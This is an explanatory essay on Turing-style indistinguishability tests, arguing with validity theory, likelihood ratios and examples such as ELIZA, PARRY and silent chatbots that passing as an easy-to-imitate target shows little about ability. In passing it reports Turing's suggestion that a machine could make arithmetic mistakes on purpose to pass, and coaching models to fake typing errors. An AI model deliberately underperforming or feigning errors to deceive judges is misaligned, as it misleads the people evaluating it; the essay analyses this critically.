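# When passing as human shows little: indistinguishability tests of behavior that is easy to imitate

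## What an indistinguishability test is and what it is used to show

An indistinguishability test is an experiment in which human judges try to tell an imitation from the real thing, and the imitation passes if they cannot. The best known is the Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a computer pretending to be a person, and tries to tell which is which. Psychiatrists have run the same kind of test on a simulated patient, and in the past few years researchers have run it on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. People often take a pass as evidence that the imitator has an ability the real person has, such as intelligence. This assumes that the imitated behavior requires that ability, which is not true of all behavior.

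Suppose a judge is connected by text to a sleeping woman and to a program that never prints anything. The judge types questions for an hour, gets no reply from either, and then has to pick out the woman. The judge can only guess, so over many rounds the program is picked as the woman about half the time and passes. The pass is fair, since over a text line the program behaves exactly as she does. But the woman can add, joke and argue about politics when she is awake, and the program can't. Its pass is no evidence of those abilities, because sleeping does not use them.

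In *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, Warwick and Shah collected transcripts of practical Turing tests in which a hidden party fell silent. In every one, the judge failed to say for certain which party was the machine. Some of the silences were malfunctions in which the computer sent nothing, or sent a few lines and stopped, according to Cosmos' *Computers 'cheat' the Turing test by staying silent*. A machine passed if judges wrongly labelled it "human", or answered "unsure", in at least three conversations out of ten. Under that rule, a program that crashes on starting could pass if enough judges answered "unsure".

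### The parts of a test

Every test of this kind has an imitator, a judge, and a target, which is the real person or group whose behavior (the target behavior) the imitator must reproduce. It also has a question that the judge must answer at the end, a pass rule that turns the judges' answers into a verdict, and usually a time limit. Changing any of these can change how much a pass shows.

The target can also be one named individual, as in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two parties who both claim to be a particular friend, and must pick the real one. When a language model with access to ten years of one researcher's messages played the impostor, the researcher's friends and colleagues chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing with so few rounds. The impostor has to sound like one person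 whom the judge knows, which is more demanding than sounding like some human or other. But the rules also make the impostor's task easier. The organizers set a topic for each round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep judges from asking what they gave their friend for a birthday, which would have ended most games at once.

Pass rules vary just as much. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish-language Turing test for which the researchers registered in advance the hypothesis that judges would identify a language model more often than chance. Judges gave 17 right answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 "undecided" in 36 games, so the model met the criterion for a pass. A machine that judges catch in 65 of every 100 games would pass under the three-in-ten rule from the tests with the silent machines but fail under the Finnish rule, provided there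 were enough games to tell 65 percent from 50.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) answer typed questions from an interrogator (C) in a separate room, who must work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man plays B, so the contest is between a human and a machine.

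The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby noted in the chapter *Validation* (1974) that these are different tests. In the first game, on his reading, the judge answers a "woman-question" and need not know that a computer is involved. In the second, the judge answers the "machine-question" of which of the two is the machine. Most people now call this second version the Turing test.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator who had five minutes to ask questions would pick out the machine correctly at most 70 percent of the time. He gave these numbers only as a forecast, though many later contests used them as the rule for passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the time and the percentage as adjustable parameters of the test. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, adds that Turing did not fix a duration or a number of games, and that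 scholars still disagree about how to score the test.

The argument from a pass to intelligence is roughly that a person needs intelligence to hold a conversation on any subject the judge raises, so if a machine converses as well as a person, whatever produces its replies probably does what intelligence does in a person. Proudfoot calls readings of this kind inductive. On these readings, success in the game is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Behaviorists instead hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On a third view, which Proudfoot has defended, a machine thinks if interrogators in the game respond to it as a thinker. The inductive reading is the relevant one for measuring an ability. It supports a conclusion only when the machine succeeds, since a machine might think and still play the game badly. It also depends on the premise that the target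 behavior takes intelligence, which is false in the case of the sleeping woman.

Turing had reasons to think that premise was safe. The interrogator may ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" and may follow up on the answers. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied with an imaginary oral examination, like those used to test whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". The examiner quotes the sonnet's first line, which compares someone to a summer's day, and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants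 to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the last answer, so a recording of somebody reading a sonnet would fail at the first follow-up question.

A giant stock of ready-made conversations would not help much either. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing and the mathematician Max Newman estimated that searching one would take "thousands of millions of years", as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing also said in that broadcast that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This was much more cautious than his 1950 forecast of fifty years for a five-minute test with an average interrogator. The difference suggests that Turing thought much of the difficulty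 lay in the freedom and length of the questioning.

The specimen answers in the 1950 paper include two tricks that require little ability. Asked for a sonnet, the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits half a minute and gives 105621, which is off by 100. Turing says later in the paper that a machine could make arithmetical mistakes on purpose in order to pass. Neither trick does much harm in an open examination, because an interrogator who gets nowhere with poetry can turn to chess. But changing the subject doesn't help if the witness has an excuse for every subject. In the 1952 discussion Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks, and Proudfoot takes these to include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local language and culture. A machine allowed to do this can choose to imitate a kind of person who is easy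 to imitate.

### Two parties or three, live or on paper, lay or expert

In the two-party 1952 version of the game, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, who may be a human or a machine. Turing worried that jurors would call every player a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong, so he wanted each to judge many times, sometimes with a real human as the player. A judge in a three-party test can compare the machine directly with a real person, and scores 50 percent by guessing, while a judge in a two-party test has only a general idea of how people talk for comparison. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model, and guessed right 68 percent of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes three-party tests in which the judge questions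 a person and a language model side by side on a split screen, for five minutes or, in a replication, fifteen.

Another advantage of the three-party format is that it makes the human player harder to imitate. The player wants the judge to decide correctly, and so has a reason to show whatever a machine might lack. A sleeping woman gives the judge no such help, and a confused or frightened patient may give very little.

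Judges can also work from transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from a three-party test. Colby had some psychiatrists interview the simulated patient PARRY live and others read the interviews afterwards. Using transcripts takes few resources, and many judges can rate the same conversation. But a reader who becomes suspicious cannot ask a question to check. If the interviewer never raised a subject that would expose the imitator, careful reading cannot make up for that omission.

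Turing wanted a jury that was "not expert about machines", a condition that Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, traces back to Turing's earlier work on chess. A judge's expertise can be knowledge of how programs behave or knowledge of the target. A psychiatrist may have years of experience with patients but know nothing about how programs behave, and would then be good at noticing an unusual patient but never suspect a program.

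### Why a weak system may pass

A system with little ability can pass for two reasons. The judges may miss a difference that would give the system away, because they have too little time, ask the wrong questions or do not know what to look for. Or the target's behavior may take so little ability to imitate that even a perfect judge could not tell the two apart.

Wellyanto and colleagues mention a clear case of judges who miss differences. Other researchers built language-model imitations of a volunteer from a decade of private messages. The imitations did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances, who recognized them as imitations. Both sets of judges assessed the same imitations of the same person, so the difference in results came from the judges.

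Turing's own paper contains an example of an undemanding target, although Turing used it to make another point. A wheel clicks round through a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds a lever, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. If a digital computer with the wheel's rules in its memory plays the imitation game against the wheel, the interrogator will never tell them apart. Turing's argument covers every machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, provided that the computer is fast enough and has enough storage for the machine it imitates. Turing measured storage by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which is about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the Manchester computer of the day. Passing as the wheel shows only that a computer can do what the wheel does.

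Better judges solve the first problem but not the second, which requires changing the target or running a trivial baseline (a program known to lack the ability) through the same test to see whether it also passes. What follows is mainly about undemanding targets and how they combine with insensitive judges, because the two often occur together in practice. Turing's first imitation game, from 1948, had both. A judge played chess in turn against a human player and a set of written rules, which a third person worked through by hand, and had to say which was which. Turing specified that the human player and the judge should both be "rather poor" at chess, so the rules had only to produce poor chess, and the judge was likely to miss an odd move.

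Good judges also do worse when the behavior is easy to imitate. A nonsensical answer strongly suggests an imitation if the judge expects an ordinary person, but not if the judge expects a patient whose speech is confused, so the judge's best questions no longer help. There may still be a difference, perhaps in the kind of nonsense, but it is small and only someone who knows such patients well is likely to notice it.

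It would be a mistake to assume that the less intelligent a target is, the easier it is to imitate. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, point out that some machines with no intelligence may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. They link the difficulty to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A device that recites a million random digits is stupid, but an imitator has to have the digits. What makes a target easy is that the judge will accept many different responses, or that the few acceptable ones are simple to produce. Four kinds of human behavior often meet that description:

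- Incoherent behavior, in which the real person's replies do not hang together, so that an irrelevant reply from the imitator is in character.
- Evasive behavior, in which the real person refuses, changes the subject or says nothing, so that the imitator never has to answer a hard question.
- Narrow behavior, in which the test covers only one small activity or topic, so that a short list of rules may be enough.
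- Impaired behavior, in which illness, injury, age or a poor command of the language makes the real person do badly, so that the imitator's failures look authentic.

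## How much a pass says about ability

Psychologists have the same difficulty with their tests. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists infer it from a person's answers or performance, and must then show that the score depends on that quality and not on something else. The methods they developed for this in the 1950s also work for indistinguishability tests, with the judges' verdict in place of the score.

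### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a "construct", an attribute that a psychologist supposes people to have and to show in a test. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. This matters when there is no accepted outside standard to check the scores against, and there is none for intelligence in Turing's sense. An employer who finds that a block-moving test predicts good workers has such a standard and need not care what the test measures.

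Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) This result alone shows only that the scores are related to sweating. If a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. More results are needed to decide between these explanations. In the example, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with another anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlations support the anxiety explanation, and the negligible ones count against ambition.

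A pass in an indistinguishability test shows that the judges could not tell the two parties apart. One interpretation of this result is that the imitator has the ability being tested, but there are others, such as that the target behavior was easy to produce.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended comparing groups that ought to differ. For example, the psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by giving it to churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Similar scores from the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale. For an indistinguishability test, the groups are systems that have the ability and systems that lack it, and a judge's verdict measures the ability only if it distinguishes between the two groups. Some recent Turing tests make this comparison by including ELIZA, a 1960s program that replies by spotting keywords.

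Cronbach and Meehl also discussed coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test still measures something real, but if it raises only the scores, the test has poor validity. Telling a language model to make typing errors and write in lower case is coaching of the second kind. It may well raise the pass rate, but it doesn't improve the model's understanding.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

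Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with quite different ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. They called every test a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait and the way of measuring it. For instance, some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which affects their scores whether the questions are about honesty or politics. A psychologist who measures one trait by one method cannot separate the two influences, so Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, with all the correlations set out in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

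One of their examples uses measurements of hunger and thirst in laboratory animals, which E. E. Anderson published in 1937. One method was an obstruction box, in which the animal must get past an obstacle to reach what it wants. The other was an activity wheel, which records how much the animal runs. The numbers in parentheses show how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
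|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | .54 | not reported | | |
| Hunger, wheel | .48 | .31 | (.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | .35 | .33 | .87 | (.92) |

The box and wheel measures of hunger correlate at .48 and those of thirst at .33, so the two methods agree somewhat. These correlations should be higher than those between hunger measured by one method and thirst measured by the other, which are .31 and .35. The hunger correlation is higher than both, but the thirst correlation is not, because the wheel's thirst score correlates slightly better with the box's hunger score than with the box's thirst score. A stricter requirement is that two measures of the same trait should correlate better than measures of different traits taken with the same apparatus. Both traits fail it, since hunger and thirst correlate at .54 in the box and .87 in the wheel. The .87 is about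 as high as the wheel's reliability, so the wheel probably measures mainly how much an animal runs, whether it is hungry or thirsty. An experimenter with only the wheel's hunger scores would have seen a reliable measure and could not have noticed the problem.

The judges' verdicts in a Turing test could have the same fault as the wheel. To check, a researcher could measure how well a range of systems follow an argument and how informally they write. Each trait would need a measure besides the judges' opinion, such as scored questions about a text for the first and a count of slang and typing errors for the second. If the verdicts correlated more strongly with the slang and error count than with the scored answers, they would lack discriminant validity as a measure of understanding. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar grid of traits and methods for language models. Its methods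 are asking directly, rewording the question, translating it, and adding a persona prompt, which tells the model what character to play. A Turing test that uses only one persona cannot separate the persona's effect from the model's ability.

Campbell and Fiske warned that discriminant validity is never complete. A researcher can show that a measure of one trait differs from particular measures of other traits, but not from everything else it might be picking up. By the same reasoning, if ELIZA fails a Turing test, that shows ELIZA's tricks aren't enough to pass it, but a better set of tricks might be.

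### How far a pass should change belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test reads a pass as probabilistic evidence. It adds that Turing never explained how much a given level of success should raise anyone's confidence that a machine is intelligent. Probability theory gives a way to work this out. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | able) / P(pass | not able)

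The likelihood ratio for a pass is the probability that a system with the ability passes, divided by the false-pass rate, which is the probability that a system without the ability passes. Multiplying the odds that a system has the ability before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems, or 20 percent, have the ability, and that 90 percent of those 200 pass, which makes 180. If the false-pass rate is 80 percent, 640 of the other 800 systems pass too. Then 180 of the 820 passes, or about 22 percent, come from able systems. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and a pass raises the probability that a system has the ability by about two percentage points. With a false-pass rate of 10 percent, only 80 systems without the ability pass, so 180 of the 260 passes, or about 69 percent, come from able systems.

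| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 5% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 96% | 2% |

At a false-pass rate of 80 percent, a failure is more informative than a pass because it cuts the probability that the system has the ability roughly in half. Changing the test so that more able systems pass would not make a pass much more informative. Even if all of them passed, the ratio would be only 1.25, and the probability of ability after a pass would be 24 percent.

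Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts opinion about language models into those who think the models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and those who think they have not passed. Someone who believes that the tests so far had a high false-pass rate can consistently accept that the models passed and doubt that they are intelligent, though people sometimes accuse the second group of changing the standard after the models met it.

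The false-pass rate depends on which incapable systems are considered. A program that types random letters would almost never pass as an ordinary person, but one written to exploit a particular contest's rules might pass often. The relevant systems are the ones people might enter, so a rate based on one crude baseline is likely to be too low.

More sessions would provide more evidence if they were independent. Ten passes at a ratio of 1.125 would then raise belief from 20 percent to about 45 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes a much stronger claim for repeated questioning in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), which compares the test to a procedure in which one party convinces another of something by answering randomly chosen questions. In one such procedure, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure. The verifier secretly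 picks one, scrambles its points and asks which it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the prover can only guess and has a 1 in 2 chance of being wrong each time, so a false claim survives ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

Shieber applies similar mathematics to conversation. If a program can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible questions, the chance that it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of a random sample of k questions is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

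This is a good argument for long tests with varied questions, but it only works if an incapable program would fail many of them. When the target is a sleeping woman, or a patient who answers everything with an unrelated complaint, the program has an acceptable reply to every question, and the thousandth is no more likely to expose it than the first. Repeating the test removes luck from the result but doesn't make the target harder to imitate. The sessions are not independent evidence, because whatever let the program pass the first one will let it pass the rest.

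### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a similar requirement without assigning probabilities to claims. Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed, "just if it is". A test's severity is the probability that it would have found the flaw. By this standard, a pass counts in favor of ability only if a system without the ability would probably have failed. A test with a false-pass rate of 80 percent would expose an incapable system only 20 percent of the time, so it is not severe. With a rate of 10 percent, it would do so 90 percent of the time.

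A test can be hard to pass without being informative. Suppose that only 10% of systems pass, and that capable and incapable systems pass at the same rate. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a pass shows nothing about whether a system has the ability.

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes claims that have survived hard tests from claims that are highly probable, and statisticians still argue about which science should aim for. A test with a high false-pass rate is bad by either standard, so we can reject one without settling that argument. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) combines Mayo's idea with Campbell and Fiske's. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to as a hypothesis, and sets up a test that an algorithm predicting something else would probably fail.

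### Why "no better than chance" is a weak result

In a three-party test, a pass usually means that the judges' accuracy did not differ from 50 percent by more than luck could explain. This null result can mean that there was no difference to find, or that the experiment was too small or the judges too poor to find one. Mayo and Spanos (2006) offer severity partly as a guard against drawing conclusions from tests that are not sensitive enough to a particular error.

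The Finnish-language Turing test was too small to show whether its judges were guessing. They were right in 17 of 33 games, or 52 percent, not counting three undecided games. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from about 35 to 67 percent. The result is therefore consistent both with guessing and with spotting the machine two times out of three. If the judges' true accuracy had been 65 percent, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect it about half the time, using the usual 5 percent threshold for a result above chance. The interval is even wider, from about 43 to 82 percent, for the friends who picked out the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds.

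A rule that counts every null result as a pass favors poor experiments, because the machine is more likely to pass when researchers run fewer games. Under equivalence testing, running fewer games makes a pass less likely. Researchers state in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, and the machine passes only if the data rule out anything larger. With a margin of 10 points, they must show that the judges' accuracy is above 40 percent and below 60 percent. In practice, they check that an entire 90 percent confidence interval lies between those figures.

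The number of forced choices this takes is approximately

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.10² ≈ 270

where 0.25 is the variance of a single guess at 50 percent and 0.10 is the margin. The first 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5 percent. The second gives a 90 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the judges really are guessing. Halving the margin to 5 points multiplies the number by four, to about 1,080. These figures assume independent choices, so an experiment in which a few judges play many games each would need more.

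The margin is a matter of judgment. When people use Turing's 70 percent forecast as a pass rule, they allow a margin of 20 points over the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a machine can pass even if judges can often tell it from a human.

Equivalence testing deals only with the uncertainty from small samples. Given enough games, the program that never prints anything would pass an equivalence test against the sleeping woman, however small the margin.

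### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists who study perception measure how well an observer can tell two things apart by a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In a three-party Turing test, imagine that each party gives the judge an impression of humanness, which varies from one conversation to the next. The impressions from humans and from machines each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The judge picks whichever party seemed more human. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so

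proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives 50 percent correct, 1 gives 76 percent and 2 gives 92 percent. The 10-point margin corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 in either direction. A negative d′ means that the machine seems more human than the people do.

A d′ near zero can mean either that the judges were poor or that the imitation was good. One check is to give the same judges an imitation with obvious faults. If they catch it nearly every time, they can at least detect faults of that kind.

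In a two-party test, the verdict also depends on how readily the judge says "machine". A suspicious judge might say it of 84 percent of machines and 50 percent of humans, and a trusting judge of 50 percent of machines and 16 percent of humans. For this test, d′ is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where hits is the proportion of machines the judge calls machines, false alarms is the proportion of humans the judge calls machines, and z is the inverse of Φ. Both judges have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling machines from people. But the machine passes as human 16 percent of the time with the suspicious judge and 50 percent with the trusting one. Under the three-in-ten pass rule, it would fail with the suspicious judge and pass with the trusting one. In a three-party test, both judges would be right 76 percent of the time.

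Turing proposed in 1952 that the jury should sometimes question real humans. This supplies the false-alarm rate, which is needed to separate sensitivity from bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) likewise recommends including clean cases when testing people who check automated work for errors, because a checker who rejects everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection. In its worked example, 100 faulty cases and 100 clean ones give d′ a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95 percent interval extends about 0.5 each way. Two-party tests therefore need large samples too.

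The pass rate of the humans in a two-party test also provides an estimate of P(pass | able). If the judges accept only 60 percent of real people as human, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is at most 60 percent, and a pass is correspondingly weaker evidence of ability.

### The objection that we judge one another by behavior

This standard may seem stricter than the one we apply to each other. We are confident that other people can think, mostly because of how they behave, though we have never measured a false-pass rate for them. Turing used this point against the demand that a machine must feel what it writes. Taken strictly, that demand would leave each of us certain only of our own mind. Turing thought this view might be logical but said it "makes communication of ideas difficult".

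Harnad (2001) argues in *Minds, Machines and Turing* that the only way to know for certain that something has a mind is to be that thing, so with everyone else we rely on what they can do. On this argument, if a machine's abilities are indistinguishable from a person's, learning that it is a machine gives us no good reason to deny it the mind we attribute to the person.

But Harnad applies this only to the whole range of what a person can do, and for a lifetime if necessary. He considers fooling 70 percent of people on one occasion scientifically meaningless. He calls a model of only part of what people can do a "toy", because there are always more ways to produce a fragment of someone's behavior than all of it. An hour of a confused patient's talk is a very small fragment, and many of the ways to produce it take no understanding. Harnad's argument therefore does not support a short test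 with an easy target.

What we knew before the test also matters. Suppose we are already 99 percent sure, from knowing other people and from the family's reports, that a human patient can normally follow a conversation. A confused interview with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 leaves us about 99 percent sure. The same interview raises our confidence in a program from 20 to 22 percent. We treat the two differently although they behaved alike because our confidence in the patient never came from the interview, so the difference is not prejudice against machines. If a machine had shared forty years of work and friendship with us, the false-pass rate of that test might be so low that our starting belief would hardly matter, and Harnad's conclusion would be much harder to reject.

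Shieber compares illness with fluency. We can sensibly say that a boy who stays in bed coughing is faking an illness to avoid school, but not that a man who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is faking his fluency. Many philosophers think intelligence is more like illness, with a hidden cause that behavior alone does not guarantee. Whichever view of intelligence is right, the comparison shows why an impaired target is a poor choice, since people can fake being unable to do something and a program that really is unable does not have to fake it.

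The philosopher Ned Block gives the best-known argument that behavior is not enough to show intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. A machine stores the list, finds the conversations that begin with what the judge has typed so far, picks one at random, and prints its next line. It would answer sensibly whatever the judge said, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behavior and not in its inner processes.

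For a practical test, Block's machine matters only if someone could build it. By his own rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. That is a fair reply if the question is what "intelligence" means. But nobody could enter such a machine in an open one-hour examination, so the argument gives no reason to expect false passes there.

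The estimate assumes, however, that the machine must always reply sensibly. Block points out that people don't always do so. They misread questions, get bored, ramble from the start, free-associate on the judge's last remark, or spend the hour complaining about the test. Block suggests that a machine might need only a small stock of prepared conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's to do as well as most people.

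## Conversation that takes little ability to imitate

Block guessed that a few tricks like ELIZA's might be enough, and there was already some evidence for this. Since the 1960s, programmers have written chatbots that understood nothing but still left some people wrong or undecided about whether they were talking to a person. Much of this success came from the characters the chatbots played. Their programmers chose a therapist, a bully, a joker and a foreign schoolboy, all of whom can say things that would sound suspicious coming from an ordinary adult.

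### How a character makes the job easier

Conversation is hard for a program mainly because each reply has to fit what the other person has just said. But some people don't respond to what is said to them. A man in a rage, for example, may shout the same few things whatever anyone says, and a program can imitate him without reading the judge's messages.

The number of acceptable replies matters too. A judge who asks for the capital of France will accept only one answer, but hundreds of replies to "How was your week?" would be acceptable. Suppose a program picks its replies at random from a list. Warwick and Shah observe that one very poor reply is often enough to give a machine away, even after ten excellent ones, so assume that the program must give ten acceptable replies in a row. If half the replies on its list are acceptable at any moment, it will succeed in about one conversation in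 a thousand. If nine in ten are acceptable, it will succeed 35 percent of the time, and if 99 in a hundred are, 90 percent. A program is therefore much more likely to get through a whole conversation if its character can say even slightly more without arousing suspicion.

A character may also excuse errors and ignorance. The judge notices that a reply is wrong but blames the speaker's age, illness or shaky English.

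Contest rules or ordinary politeness may also restrict the range of questions. This lets a programmer prepare answers in advance, and it can stop the judge from asking a question that would expose the program.

### ELIZA's therapist

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program that takes its replies from a replaceable set of rules called a script. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his best-known script imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encourages patients to talk and often hands their own words back to them. If a user types "You are very helpful", the program works out its reply in three steps:

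1. Keyword. The program looks up each word, from left to right, in a small dictionary of keywords, and finds "you". It also swaps "I" and "you" as it goes, so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".
2. Decomposition. Each keyword has a list of patterns, which the program tries in order. One pattern is any words, then "I remind you of", then any words. This does not match, so the program tries the next, which is any words, then "I are", then any words. This one matches, and it splits off "very helpful" as a separate piece.
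3. Reassembly. Each pattern has its own list of templates for a reply. The program puts the piece it split off into the template "What makes you think I am ..." and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time this pattern matches again, the program uses the next template, so it doesn't repeat one until it has used them all. The program needs no information about what "helpful" means.

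Some keywords outrank others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word are usually thinking of somebody specific. The program therefore replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it may print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". It can also return to an earlier message, because it stores reworded copies of some sentences containing "my". In the paper's sample conversation, the user's last message is "Bullies", and ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend whom the user mentioned near the start. The program printed this question because it found no keyword in "Bullies", although the reply sounds like a therapist making a connection. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

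Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview for ELIZA because one of the two speakers can adopt "the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose and does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In a later interview quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum made the same point with a psychiatrist who asks about San Francisco's fishing fleet. The therapist's ignorance looks like technique, and almost any question about the patient's last remark is acceptable. Most of the apparent intelligence comes from the patient, who credits the therapist with background knowledge and reasoning that the program does not have.

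Weizenbaum reports that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which he calls "a striking form of Turing's test". He gives no numbers and did not run a controlled test, but he asks what experimental design would make such a test more rigorous. Controlled tests that include ELIZA came decades later. A program with only ELIZA's stock remarks might be enough for a few exchanges with a talkative patient, though it could not echo anything the patient said.

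Weizenbaum did not offer ELIZA as an intelligent machine. He held that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, not whether they can keep a conversation going. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands can infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA cannot make this inference because it discards almost all of its input. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and that it became famous as a chatbot by accident.

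### Saying nothing at all

Psychiatrists had done no better than chance at telling transcripts of Colby's PARRY from transcripts of real paranoid patients. In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, quoted in Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Weizenbaum parodied that experiment by choosing behavior that takes no ability to imitate. He announced a model of "infantile autism" that responds exactly as the patient does, "not at all", and has the advantage of running "on a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all".

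This is wrong as a description of autism, since many autistic people speak fluently and those who do not speak still respond and communicate. But the argument only requires some patient who never answers. The typewriter would pass as that patient, as the silent program passes as the sleeping woman, yet it explains nothing about the patient's condition, so passing is not enough to validate a model of an illness. However, the letter does not show that PARRY explained as little as the typewriter, because paranoid patients do answer questions and a silent typewriter would soon fail to pass as one. The computer scientist Michael Arbib published a contrary view in the same journal that September, and Weizenbaum replied. Colby (1975), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, granted that asking judges which party is the machine is not a stringent test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as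 being human".

Some programs have accidentally behaved like Weizenbaum's typewriter. At the Royal Society in London on June 7, 2014, a chatbot called Cleverbot sent nothing during an entire five-minute test. According to Warwick and Shah, who ran the event, the judge tried "is no response an answer", "silence is golden" and "shhh", and then marked it "unsure". At the University of Reading in 2008, a program called Brother Jerome repeatedly sent blank messages, and judges marked it "unsure" in 4 of its 12 tests. This is 33 percent, enough to pass under the three-in-ten rule. Warwick and Shah say it would be "churlish" to claim that Brother Jerome passed, but that the rule leads to this result if applied strictly. Each program was the worst at conversation at its event. Having no program would have worked as well, and Warwick and Shah point out that one could remove the computer altogether.

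As far as they know, no judge has ever called a silent machine human, so the silent machines' scores came entirely from "unsure" answers. The target did not help, at least in Cleverbot's case. The person in the other half of the test chatted fluently, and the judge correctly marked that person as human. The judge also knew that each pair contained one machine, which had to be the silent party, so Cleverbot would almost certainly have lost if the judge had had to choose.

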